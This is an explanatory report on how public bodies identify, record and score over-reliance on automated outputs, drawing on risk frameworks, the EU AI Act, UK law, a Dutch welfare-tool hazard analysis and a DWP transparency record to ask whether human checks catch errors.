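# Over-reliance on automated outputs in public-sector AI risk assessment: how it is identified and scored, and whether human checks catch errors

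## Over-reliance, human checks and risk registers

Over-reliance on an automated output means accepting or acting on it when one should have questioned or rejected it. Researchers first studied the problem among airline crews. It now also concerns public administration because many automated decision systems in government are only partly automated (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023, *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). Software produces a score, a flag or a recommendation, and an official makes the decision. Public bodies often promise that this official will review each output before it takes effect, which this report calls a human check. Empirical evidence is needed to show whether officials who review outputs catch the wrong ones.

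In an invented case, a woman receives a benefit whose amount depends on her income, and she uploads three months of bank statements. A tool reads them and suggests a category for each payment. It suggests "regular monthly earnings" for a payment of £900 that is actually holiday pay a former employer owed her when she left. The official who must confirm the category has forty cases to clear that day, about eleven minutes each, and this one looks much like the rest. He approves the suggestion, and her award falls by £400 a month. He could have caught the error from the statements in the file, which show the payment in only one of the three months, with the reference "final hol pay".

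### What counts as over-reliance

The approval was over-reliance because the official could have seen the error and his job required him to look. Over-reliance depends on what the official could and should have checked, not on how the case turned out. Suppose instead that the employer had paid the holiday money in three monthly instalments, with no reference, and that nothing else in the file explained them. An official could read every page, agree with the tool and still be wrong. That reliance would be justified, even though the claimant would lose the same money.

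This complicates measurement because a catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects) counts both versions of the case as misses. A low catch rate may therefore mean that reviewers are hurried or that files lack the facts they need, and these problems call for different remedies. Correct payments can also hide a failure to check. If an official approves forty cases without reading them and the tool happens to be right every time, the payments won't show that the official checked nothing.

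Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence for it warrants, is one cause of over-reliance. The official may have noticed the payment reference and let the tool's label outweigh it. He may equally have had a low opinion of the tool and approved the label because eleven minutes was too little time to check three bank statements. Kazim and Tomlinson conclude from earlier research that people under heavy mental load may over-rely on a system even when they have little trust in it. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a short guide for the public sector, reports that some officials use an algorithm despite misgivings about it, while some who trust it don't use it. A survey of how much staff trust a tool is therefore weak evidence of how often they over-rely on it.

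Complacency is reduced monitoring. After two hundred correct categories in a row, an official may stop opening the bank statements, so he never checks the label against the payment reference. The result looks the same as automation bias, because the wrong label goes through in both cases, but the fix is probably different. Putting the bank statement on the same screen as the label could help an official who has stopped looking, but it would help less with one who reads the statement and still defers to the label.

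Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct output. Suppose the £900 really was a monthly salary and the tool labelled it properly, but the official changed the label because he had seen the tool make a mistake that morning. The department overpays the claimant and later asks for the money back. Kazim and Tomlinson cite experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had watched an automated aid make errors later distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone explained why the aid might err. Telling staff to be more sceptical will therefore also lead them to reject more correct outputs.

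### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool missed

The official in the benefits case made an error of commission by following wrong advice. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the tool failed to flag it. Suppose the same claimant had also uploaded a letter saying that her disabled father had moved in with her, which would raise her award. The tool should flag changes of circumstance but does not flag this one. The official works through the flags, finds none about the move and never opens the letter. He has treated the absence of a flag as an output showing that nothing had changed.

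Omissions are harder for a human check to catch than wrong recommendations. A wrong recommendation appears on the screen, where the official can disagree with it. To catch a missing flag, the official has to go through the file as if the tool did not exist, which takes the time the department bought the tool to save. A department that asks officials only to confirm or reject outputs is not really asking them to look for omissions.

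A correct output can also lead to a bad decision. Kazim and Tomlinson describe officials who treat one accurate piece of information as if it were the whole case, or who apply a recommendation meant for one kind of decision to another. For example, a tool might correctly label a payment as earnings, and the official might then forget to deduct the claimant's childcare costs.

These distinctions come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use of automation from misuse, their word for over-reliance, and disuse, meaning neglect or under-use. They also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who remain. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. On that view, an explanation of the £400 loss should include both the forty-case queue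 and the official's conduct.

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborator Kathleen Mosier developed the distinction between errors of omission and commission. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simulated flight task in which students working with a fallible monitoring aid made both kinds of error. She and colleagues also published the task in 1999. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it.

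It is less certain how well this applies to a benefits office. Kazim and Tomlinson warn against presuming that an official who works with an automated system must be biased towards it. Zerilli and colleagues screened 514 records on AI in government, kept 35 systematic reviews, and were surprised to find that little of this literature dealt with automation bias. Newer tools also differ from a cockpit alarm. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a medical review, argues that a fluent recommendation from a language model makes readers look less hard for other interpretations. If that is right, a tool that explained in a tidy paragraph why the £900 was earnings would be harder to doubt than one that only labelled it as earnings.

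### What a risk register contains

Public bodies usually record a risk such as over-reliance in a risk register, a table that lists each risk with its score, owner and planned response. *Maintaining an Entity’s Risk Profile* (2016), from Australia's Department of Finance, lists the typical contents as the risk event and its category, its causes, links to risks in other registers, the controls and a rating of their effectiveness, and ratings of the risk before and after those controls. A Government of Canada template also has fields for the risk owner and the response, with options to mitigate the risk, accept and monitor it, withdraw, transfer it or share it.

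A control is a measure meant to make a risk less likely or less harmful. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK Government's general guidance for public bodies, defines the term broadly enough to include policies, procedures, devices and everyday practices. It divides controls into four types: preventive, directive, detective and corrective. A human check is both detective and corrective, because the official is supposed to find wrong outputs and correct them. Staff training and written instructions are mostly directive.

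Inherent risk is the risk before accounting for controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. The difference depends on how well the controls work, and the Government of Canada template has a five-point scale for rating this, from "totally ineffective" to "fully effective". Rating a human check accurately requires some idea of the share of errors it catches. A manager without that information can still choose a rating based only on the fact that the check exists.

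Here is how two entries might look for the invented benefits tool, with words in place of the numerical scores that most registers use.

| Field | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The tool puts income in the wrong category and the wrong award goes out | Officials approve categories without examining the evidence |
| Cause | Unclear payment references | Heavy caseload, trust in the tool |
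| Inherent risk | High | High |
| Control | An official reviews every category | Training, and a reminder on the screen |
| Control effectiveness | Substantially effective | Partially effective |
| Residual risk | Low | Medium |
| Owner | Head of digital services | Head of operations |

### The check as a control and as a risk

Each entry looks sensible by itself, but the two are inconsistent. The low residual risk in entry A depends on officials examining the evidence, and entry B records a medium risk that they do not. If B is right, A's control is weaker than "substantially effective" and its residual risk is higher than "low". A different manager owns each entry and could update it for years without changing the other.

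The main difficulty in treating over-reliance as one more risk on the list is that the human check is the control for other risks, and over-reliance is the failure of that control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes human oversight as a control and safety layer within a larger system of risk management, and proposes judging its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It also notes that overseers can miss inaccurate outputs or introduce errors of their own. The UK Government's Orange Book similarly warns that controls in general may not produce the intended outcome and may create new risks.

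One weak check can affect several entries at once. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) includes rules on human involvement among its treatments for poor accuracy, and its example of a safeguard against both unfair treatment and harm to people is a "human-in-the-loop", a person who reviews the system's work. A department that follows this advice could cite the same overworked official against all of those risks. The Orange Book does tell departments to ask how they identify risks that depend on one another. A department that did this thoroughly would link entry B to every entry that relies on the check and revise them together.

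The toolkit also suggests telling users that they rely on outputs at their own risk and must verify them. It classes this treatment as "transference", the shifting of liability or responsibility to somebody else. The label is accurate, because the instruction changes who answers for the £400 but gives the official no more than the same eleven minutes. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

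Government Communications, the UK civil service's communications function, says in *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) that a reviewer needs enough time, relevant expertise, and the authority or psychological safety to challenge an output. In the toolkit's fictional example, a hiring manager called Sarah must quality-assure an AI tool's scores before she shortlists candidates. She reads each score and its short rationale, finds both plausible and changes nothing, reasoning that her organisation would be unlikely to provide an unreliable tool. Because Sarah does carry out the review, a risk register would show the control as operating. Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

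### Why public services are especially exposed

The first factor is caseload. Zerilli and colleagues chose policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare for their legal review partly because governments are responsible for very large numbers of people in these areas, which gives them a reason to adopt AI. Large caseloads also leave reviewers short of time, and a mistake in the tool can recur in every similar file. Reducing caseloads would help, but perhaps only up to a point. Kazim and Tomlinson cite work suggesting that too light a mental load can also increase automation bias, because people put too little effort into the task. An official who only has to press "approve" may therefore be at risk even with few cases.

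A weak human check can expose a department to legal challenge as well as to wrong payments. In the United Kingdom, an official who holds a discretionary power must actually exercise it, and Zerilli and colleagues think that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches that principle. Kazim and Tomlinson add that it may also breach the duty to inquire into the relevant facts, although in 2023 the courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

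People who depend on public services usually cannot go elsewhere, so a department loses no business when it gets a benefit claim wrong. A bank's customers can leave if it keeps misreading their statements, and losing enough of them gives the bank a reason to find out why.

She may not know that it has. Her letter gives the new amount, but she has little to compare it with unless the letter also shows how the department classified the £900. After an error of omission, there may be no letter, because the records show no change. The UK Government's AI toolkit lists a rise in complaints as one measurable impact of a risk, but a claimant who doesn't know about an error won't complain about it, so a count of complaints will miss her £400 a month.

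## Where official risk frameworks place over-reliance

Whether a register contains an entry like B, for officials who approve outputs without examining the evidence, depends partly on the framework it is based on. A register can record over-reliance as a separate risk with its own score and owner, or as a cause of another risk, such as a wrong award. It can also treat over-reliance as a weakness in the human check and give that control a lower effectiveness rating.

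A department can record over-reliance in its risk register as a separate entry, as a cause of other risks, or by lowering the rating of the human check. A separate entry makes somebody responsible for over-reliance but leaves the other entries unchanged. If over-reliance is listed as a cause, it has no score and appears alongside causes such as unclear payment references. Lowering the rating of the human check is probably the most accurate treatment, because it raises the residual risk of every entry that depends on that check. A thorough department would use all three, but most official frameworks steer departments towards one or none.

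### The UK toolkit's nine categories

The UK Government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in September 2026, sorts risks into nine categories: financial, legal and regulatory compliance, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability and governance, contestability and redress, technical robustness, security, and people and the environment. Over-reliance is not one of them, and none of the nine definitions mentions a person accepting a wrong output.

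The toolkit covers the person who checks outputs under technical robustness, which concerns the system's ability to function reliably. It prompts teams to consider whether the system's performance depends partly on its users, for example because they review its work, and if so, whether those users have the expertise and information they need. A team could answer both questions truthfully for the invented benefits tool and still miss the problem, which was that the official lacked time. He knew what counts as earnings, and the bank statements were in the file. A further prompt about "additional resources" for such users could cover a smaller caseload, but only if the team thinks of it.

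Human checks appear more often among the remedies. The toolkit sorts treatments into avoidance, limitation, transference and acceptance, and includes human checks on outputs in three of the four.

| Risk | What people should do | Treatment type |
|---|---|---|
| Poor accuracy | Take part in decisions, to a level that policy sets | Limitation |
| Poor accuracy | Learn to interpret outputs and detect errors | Limitation |
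| Poor accuracy | Review outputs and decisions when performance goes outside set limits | Avoidance |
| Poor accuracy | Verify outputs, which they use at their own risk | Transference |
| Hallucinations and misinformation | Check AI-generated content for accuracy | Transference |

Checking by users is the only treatment on the list for hallucinations, the false statements that a generative model presents as fact. This moves responsibility to users, but the toolkit defines transference as moving it to the third parties best placed to manage a risk, and an official who uses her own department's software is not a third party.

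The label may also affect whether a colleague asks for evidence that the check works. A manager who records the check as a limitation is claiming that it reduces the risk, while one who records it as a transference is only naming who is responsible.

The toolkit presents its questions and treatments as a starting point, so teams can add over-reliance themselves. They would have to choose a category for it, and could reasonably pick technical robustness, accountability or people. The choice matters because the Government Digital Service encourages departments to share their AI risk logs so that central teams can decide which risks deserve work on their causes. If departments file over-reliance under different categories, central teams would have to read the individual entries to see that they describe the same problem.

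The toolkit's list of impacts includes dependence, both as a loss of human skills that makes it hard to return to manual work and as disruption when a system goes down. Both concern what a department can do without the tool. Accepting wrong outputs while the tool is running is a different problem, although the two may be connected. An official who hasn't categorised a payment unaided for three years is probably worse at spotting a wrong category.

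### A category that has the name but not the problem

Government Communications published its toolkit on "hidden" AI risks in June 2025, and one of its six categories is "Human Connection and Technological Overreliance". The category mostly concerns the loss of people from roles, such as replacing a call centre with a chatbot, rather than officials accepting outputs without checking them. Its questions cover whether a technical solution might undermine support for a better non-technical one, whether removing staff could harm vulnerable people, and whether a tool might erode valued expertise, as in the historical decline of stonemasonry and thatching.

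Unchecked outputs fall under a different category, "Quality Assurance". Its prompt questions cover whether staff know enough about the subject to judge an output, whether time pressure could stop them from checking, and whether managers might shrink the team because they assume the tool can do the work. A truthful answer to the time-pressure question would have exposed the problem in the benefits office, because the team would have had to write down forty cases at eleven minutes each.

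To illustrate the problem, the toolkit describes an imaginary analyst, Nithya, who has a tight deadline and knows little about the policy she must research. She quickly checks the tool's text for obvious errors but doesn't compare it with official sources, then pastes it into a briefing that colleagues later cite.

The guidance says, "Do not rely on human oversight to mitigate risks". It explains that oversight needs trained people with expertise, time and authority. Expertise includes a basic understanding of the algorithm, its data and its likely biases. Authority includes enough seniority or organisational backing to escalate concerns about both a single output and how colleagues are using the tool.

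Government Communications therefore uses all three placements. It treats poor checking as a risk under quality assurance. Poor checking is a cause in the toolkit's account of Sarah, the hiring manager who changed none of the AI tool's scores, because her undue trust in the tool contributes to discriminatory recruitment. It is also the reason given for doubting the human check. Sarah's account includes earlier causes, namely her employer's decisions to buy the tool and to make the training optional, so a risk team can address those as well as her trust in the tool.

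The evidence behind these categories is thin, as the guidance acknowledges. Its developers used thought experiments because they had few past failures to study. They also screened a sample of early prompts to Assist, the generative AI tool that Government Communications built for government communicators, and imagined how each use could go wrong. People who draft communications plans and summarise documents face some of the same pressures as benefits officials, but they don't usually clear a queue of near-identical recommendations. The categories identify possible failures but don't measure how often they occur.

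### Lists of harms and catalogues of risks

A framework can also leave over-reliance out because it lists only outcomes. The Australian Government's *Appendix* of risk consequences helps agencies rate how bad an AI failure would be, from insignificant to severe. It has eight kinds of harm:

- less accessible or inclusive public services
- unfair discrimination
- stereotyping or demeaning representations
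- harm to people, businesses or the environment
- compromised privacy
- security concerns arising from the data
- security concerns arising from how the agency builds or buys the system
- damage to the government's reputation or to public confidence

There is a reasonable case for not listing over-reliance as a separate harm. It harms nobody until a wrong output goes uncorrected, and the harm is then the lost £400, which fits under harm to people. Listing over-reliance as well would count the same event twice.

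The severity levels depend on whether somebody catches the error. In the Australian table, discrimination is "insignificant" if staff identify it proactively and deal with it before it causes harm, and an accessibility problem is insignificant if they resolve it quickly. An assessor who assumes that a caseworker will spot mistakes can therefore justify a low rating for consequences, and the table has no row on over-reliance to prompt her to test that assumption.

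The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, comes closer to treating over-reliance as a risk of its own. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a voluntary guide, describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. One of them, "human-AI configuration", covers automation bias and over-reliance, along with aversion to algorithms, treating a system as if it were human, and emotional entanglement with it. The profile labels its suggested actions with the risks they address, so a team can find those for human-AI configuration.

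Combining aversion and over-reliance reminds teams that people can reject good outputs as well as accept bad ones, but a combined entry works poorly in a risk register. If a warning to staff reduced one error and increased the other, the shared score might not change, and a manager could not tell from it which error had gone up or down.

The *AI Risk Repository* (2024), which Slattery and colleagues compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew 777 risks from 43 existing classifications and sorted them into seven domains. "Overreliance and unsafe use" is a subdomain of human-computer interaction, alongside the loss of human agency and autonomy. It covers both emotional dependence on AI and misplaced trust in its answers. Government Communications says it built on MIT's typology, among others, but it uses "overreliance" for a category with rather different contents.

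The repository also classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Over-reliance is hard to classify this way because it can have more than one cause. In the benefits case, the tool produced the wrong label, an official approved it, and a manager set the size of the queue. A single code for the cause must omit some of these factors, and the official is the easiest person to blame.

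### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law is more specific than any of these lists about the person doing the checking. The AI Act places over-reliance within its rules on human oversight, which makes it a weakness in a control. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret or override its output, and stop the system. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on outputs, which the Act calls automation bias.

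Making officials aware of automation bias is a modest aim, given what Parasuraman and Manzey concluded about training. An official who understands the bias may still have too many cases to check each one properly. The duty also falls on the provider, who designs the screen but usually has no control over the caseload. A pop-up reminding officials that they may be over-relying on the tool would help meet Article 14 but might do very little for the claimant.

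Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the law considers a second check disproportionate, although a false match in those areas could do great damage.

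The Act also requires the deployer, the body that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. These requirements overlap heavily with Government Communications' conditions but don't mention time. A court or regulator might read "support" to include a manageable caseload, but it might not, since the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

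Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by area of use. The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out what the assessment must contain, including the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, complaint mechanisms, and a description of how the body will carry out human oversight. The article requires only that description on oversight, so a department could comply by explaining that an official confirms every category, without estimating how many wrong ones that official would catch.

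None of these three duties applies yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their area of use, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. For AI in regulated products, the oversight duties start on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley says the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the original obligations were due to start.

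Systems already in use when the rules start will fall under them only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits tool that goes live in November 2027 and doesn't change significantly could therefore run for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied to it. The European Parliament and Council also softened a separate training duty. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

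Even when the duties apply, much will depend on how each public body sets up its checks. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) examined 37 official documents on AI assurance, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU. Both sets called for more than appointing a reviewer. Some UK guidance, for example, recommends testing whether non-technical users can identify hallucinations, bias and off-topic answers. But organisations still had important choices to make about how to carry out and evaluate human review.

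One such choice is which outputs a person sees. Yorke used eight configurations of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. A simple rule sent any output scoring below 0.99 to a hypothetical reviewer, and it flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration. The scores did not always reflect confidence in the final answer, so other scoring methods might give a narrower range. Still, two departments that both promise human review of uncertain outputs could review very different shares of their outputs.

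### UK law on meaningful involvement and discretion

In the United Kingdom, over-reliance can change the legal status of a decision. Under data-protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as based solely on automated processing if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell that person about it and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information.

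A department may believe these safeguards don't apply to it because an official approves every category. If the official approves them without checking, the department could be wrong, and it may have no process for telling claimants or hearing their objections. Over-reliance would then be a legal-compliance risk in the UK toolkit's terms, as well as any other type of risk the department had classed it as.

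The Act does not specify how much attention an official must give a case. It directs decision-makers to consider how far a decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics), and it lets ministers make further rules on what counts as meaningful human involvement. Approving a file without reading it presumably does not count, but it is less clear whether reading the statements for a minute and then deferring to the label does. The remedy also has a weakness, because a claimant who obtains human intervention may get a second official who sees the same screen and has the same queue of cases.

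An older objection to over-reliance comes from administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. A person given a discretion by Parliament generally can't hand it to someone else. In the *Lavender* case of 1970, a minister refused planning permission for gravel extraction because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court held that the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. By the same reasoning, an official who always follows a risk score has let its designers decide.

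The related rule against fettering prevents officials from applying a policy so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases. In *British Oxygen* (1971), the House of Lords accepted that an authority with many similar applications may adopt a policy close to a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. A public body may therefore give a tool's recommendation considerable weight, but it risks breaching the rule if its officials would ignore a letter explaining why a case is different.

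Both rules concern how the official decided, so a decision can be unlawful even if its result was sensible. A register of harms would miss such a case. But the rules fit some uses of AI better than others. Whether £900 is holiday pay, for example, is mostly a question of fact, and a claimant might do better to argue that the official failed to make reasonable inquiries. To make any of these arguments, a claimant must also know what happened and have the means to go to court.

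### How teams look for the risk in advance

Legal duties and categories are of little use if nobody on the project considers that an official might approve cases without reading them. The simplest aid is a list of prompt questions, but the problems it helps people identify depend heavily on its wording. For example, two UK toolkits both include questions about the reviewer's expertise, but one also covers the information the reviewer has, while the other covers time pressure. Neither includes a question about what a reviewer must do to disagree with the tool.

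In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that the project has already failed and works out what could have caused it. This makes it easier to raise awkward possibilities, such as officials no longer reading the files, because people are answering a question rather than accusing a colleague. Government Communications describes its method as a pre-mortem and compares it to guessing, before a flight, what the aircraft's black box might record.

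The Assist team tried this on its own tool. It interviewed and surveyed users and read random samples of anonymised prompts to learn how people used it. Many early users were summarising documents or drafting communications plans, so the team considered whether Assist was good at those tasks and what could go wrong if more people used it that way. Workshops with colleagues added more possibilities, bringing the list to more than 100 hypothetical risks.

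That was too many to manage, so in further workshops the team ranked the risks by expected likelihood and severity and kept 33 as priorities across the six categories. It assigned each category to one member and met for 45 minutes every fortnight to discuss what members had noticed. Over time it demoted risks that had not materialised or that it thought it had dealt with, and added new ones.

The fortnightly meeting is probably the most useful part to copy, because the team admitted that likelihood and impact were hard to judge in advance and kept revising its judgements. But demoting risks that don't appear to have materialised could be a mistake with over-reliance. A data breach usually becomes known, whereas over-reliance produces briefings and decisions that look finished, so the team may never learn of an error that a user missed. Government Communications gives login rates and staff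 surveys about usage and attitudes as examples of monitoring data. These could show whether people use Assist and like it, but not how many wrong outputs they let through.

### Tracing a loss back through the caseworker

Hazard analysis takes more work. It starts with a harm that an organisation wants to prevent and works back through everyone who could have stopped it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies one version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to a welfare tool in an unnamed Dutch city. STPA comes from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and energy. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system adequately, so the analysis does not stop at the last person who made a mistake.

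The tool, Avola, is a rule engine. Developers translated the written law on welfare eligibility into rules, legal experts validated them, and the software applies them to an applicant's data. According to the city's public algorithm register, Avola supports a caseworker, who makes the final decision.

The analysis starts with a list of losses, which for Avola included an eligible person being denied benefits, the system performing worse, and a citizen being unable to contest a decision.

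The next step is to map who controls whom and what feedback each receives. de Troya and colleagues drafted the map from the register and other documents. Six people then annotated it in workshops: two municipal staff who worked on algorithm governance, two from the municipal ombudsman, and two from civil-society organisations. The municipal staff added the aldermen who commission the system and the political bodies above them. The civil-society staff added complaint routes, including the data-protection authority and the civil courts. One of the ombudsman's staff said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

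The analysts then look for unsafe control actions, which are things a controller does, or fails to do, that could lead to a loss. The relevant one here is a caseworker approving a wrong Avola recommendation. The researchers identified automation bias as a cause of this action, and the tool's opaque logic as a cause of the bias. STPA also has a checklist of ways an action can be unsafe, such as happening too late or when nobody needs it. Applying that checklist to overrides would lead a team to consider under-reliance as well, since a caseworker might overturn a correct recommendation.

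Finally, the analysts write scenarios that connect these pieces. In one, Avola receives out-of-date information about an applicant from a government database and recommends refusal. The caseworker thinks of Avola as software that simply implements the law, so he doesn't suspect the errors he might expect from a statistical model. He approves the refusal, and an eligible person gets nothing. The rules could all be correct, but the tool applied them to the wrong facts, a mistake a person might have caught by asking the applicant.

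A civil-society participant raised the conditions in which caseworkers decide, which the register could not show. Caseworkers may be short of time, and those who depart from Avola's recommendation may have to write a report justifying their decision, which quality-assurance staff then check. If agreement requires no such report, the office has made it easier to follow the tool than to question it. Quality assurance would look like a second control on a risk register, but here it could weaken the first control, the caseworker's own review of the recommendation.

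In a second scenario, the refused applicant complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody looks for patterns across complaints, no one tells the developer about the fault, and the next applicant with old data gets the same recommendation. In the remaining scenarios, people challenge the tool through the ombudsman and the courts, and may find that the city's documents don't contain the technical detail they need.

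All of this is hypothetical. The researchers did not find a caseworker who had approved a wrong recommendation, and they did the full analysis themselves after the workshops. None of the study's eight participants was a caseworker, which is a serious gap in an account of why caseworkers might defer to a tool. Someone who uses Avola every day could have explained whether the justification report is a real burden or takes only two lines.

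Even so, the exercise did what a category heading would not. It linked over-reliance to a specific loss and to several things the city could change, from the age of its data to the paperwork for disagreeing with a recommendation. It also led the researchers to look for an error rate in the city's own impact assessment. Asked there how it measured Avola's errors, the city answered that they happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without an error rate, the city could not estimate how many wrong recommendations reached its caseworkers, let alone how many they approved.

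## What published government records say about it

Some public bodies publish transparency records, which describe an algorithmic tool, its purpose, its risks and the role humans play. The records show which risks officials thought worth recording and how they planned to address them. Each department writes the records for its own tools, so they are good evidence of what the department promised but weak evidence of what its staff do.

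### Who must publish, and what they fill in

In the United Kingdom, these records follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that the government released in November 2021 and made mandatory for its departments in February 2024. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires records from ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and from arm's-length bodies that serve the public or routinely deal with it. Councils and police forces can publish records voluntarily. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed two police submissions in its *Response* to an enquiry about them.

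A department must publish a record for any tool in pilot or full use that either deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. Scoring or prioritising cases can count as influence. A department doesn't need to publish a record when a civil servant uses Microsoft Copilot to summarise an internal meeting. That exclusion keeps the workload down but leaves out a lot of everyday reliance on AI. For example, the Government Communications toolkit describes an imaginary analyst, Nithya, who pasted unchecked text into a briefing. Her mistake would probably never appear in a transparency record.

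Enforcement is fairly light. Under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department can either publish a record or show how it plans to. Teams seeking approval for some higher-risk spending must explain how they are complying, but answering "no" does not automatically lead to rejection.

Publication has still picked up. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. By mid-2026 the UK government's search page for the records listed 37 organisations. Readers can filter by fields such as organisation, region and stage of development, but not by type of risk. To find every record that mentions over-reliance, they therefore have to guess which words each author used.

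The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has a short first tier for the general public and a longer second tier for specialists. The second tier includes three fields relevant to over-reliance, which cover human decisions and review, required training, and risks and their mitigations. Guidance in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) suggests around 150 words for the section on how the tool fits into decisions, which includes both review and training. That leaves little room to say more than that an official reviews every output.

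The guidance suggests six categories of risk: the data, the use of the tool, how well it works, its outputs and decisions, the organisation, and public engagement. Over-reliance could go under use of the tool or under outputs and decisions. There is no field for likelihood or impact, so a department may have scored the risk internally even if its published record shows no score.

The guidance gives one hint about how to measure a human check, in its worked example of a fictional council that uses software to allocate secondary school places. The council counts how many of the software's decisions staff override and how many appeals succeed. The override count would show whether staff ever disagree with the software, but not what share of its errors they catch, because they may change correct allocations and miss wrong ones.

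Before publication, a central team reviews each record for plain language and completeness. According to the guidance, this is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself", so the team does not verify a department's claim that its human review is thorough.

### The medical-matching record

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) comes close to naming over-reliance directly in *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, published in February 2025. The record describes a tool used for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit that people can claim when illness or disability limits how much they can work. Claimants describe their condition in their own words on the online form, and someone then has to match that description to a code in DWP's list of recognised conditions.

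In July 2020 DWP introduced software that suggested a code for a claimant's condition by comparing spellings. It turned "Chronic Fatigue" into "Chronic Renal Failure", and matched a partly amputated foot to "Partially Sighted". It got 35% of conditions right, and agents had to correct the rest by hand. In 2024 DWP replaced it with a small language model that compares meanings. The model converts the claimant's description into a list of 384 numbers and picks the condition whose numbers are closest. It was right 87% of the time on a sample of 360 conditions that claimants had entered. DWP's more recent figure is a monthly average of 91.4%.

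Other software uses the closest match to register the claim before an agent reviews the case and decides on the award. DWP says agents must approve the suggested match and correct it if it is wrong. But the matched code is already in the system when agents see it, so a wrong one will probably stay there unless somebody changes it.

DWP lists a risk that the human review "is not meaningful". It addresses this by training staff to check the result rather than just accept it, and by putting a task on the agent's screen to check the code and the medical evidence. It says the training also helps staff avoid "unintentional automated decision making". This wording resembles the legal test of meaningful human involvement, so DWP may have been as concerned about the legal status of its decisions as about wrong codes.

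DWP usefully named the risk, but its response is thin. It covers training but gives no caseload or time allowance for the review. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, and an agent can complete an on-screen task without looking hard at the evidence. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly warned of officials who superficially approve automated decisions without the time, training or understanding to contribute.

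DWP reports that the tool has saved 42,500 hours over more than 780,000 cases since 2020, or a little over three minutes a case. It says the tool reduces the time agents spend reading documents to decide whether the tool has captured the condition correctly. Since agents check the tool's output by reading those documents, the saving may be harmless if the screen now shows them the right evidence, but it could equally mean that they check less.

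DWP also relies on human review to address two other risks in the same record, wrong matches and bias. It concedes that a wrong match could still get through if both the tool and the agent make a mistake. But it does not reassess either risk given its own concern that the review may not be meaningful. The two entries in the invented benefits register had the same inconsistency.

The record contains no likelihood, impact or catch rate. An outsider would struggle to estimate even the impact, because DWP doesn't explain what happens to a claimant whose condition has the wrong code. A wrong code might delay the award, change it or make no difference.

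DWP says that it constantly analyses and reviews the tool's 91.4% accuracy figure. The same record describes a plan to check the new model in live use. DWP would log conditions and matches for a couple of days, and operational staff would judge whether a sample of the matches was appropriate. Logging would be limited to this period because claimants may type sensitive details into the box. But the check was "still outstanding" because operations staff seemed content with the tool's accuracy.

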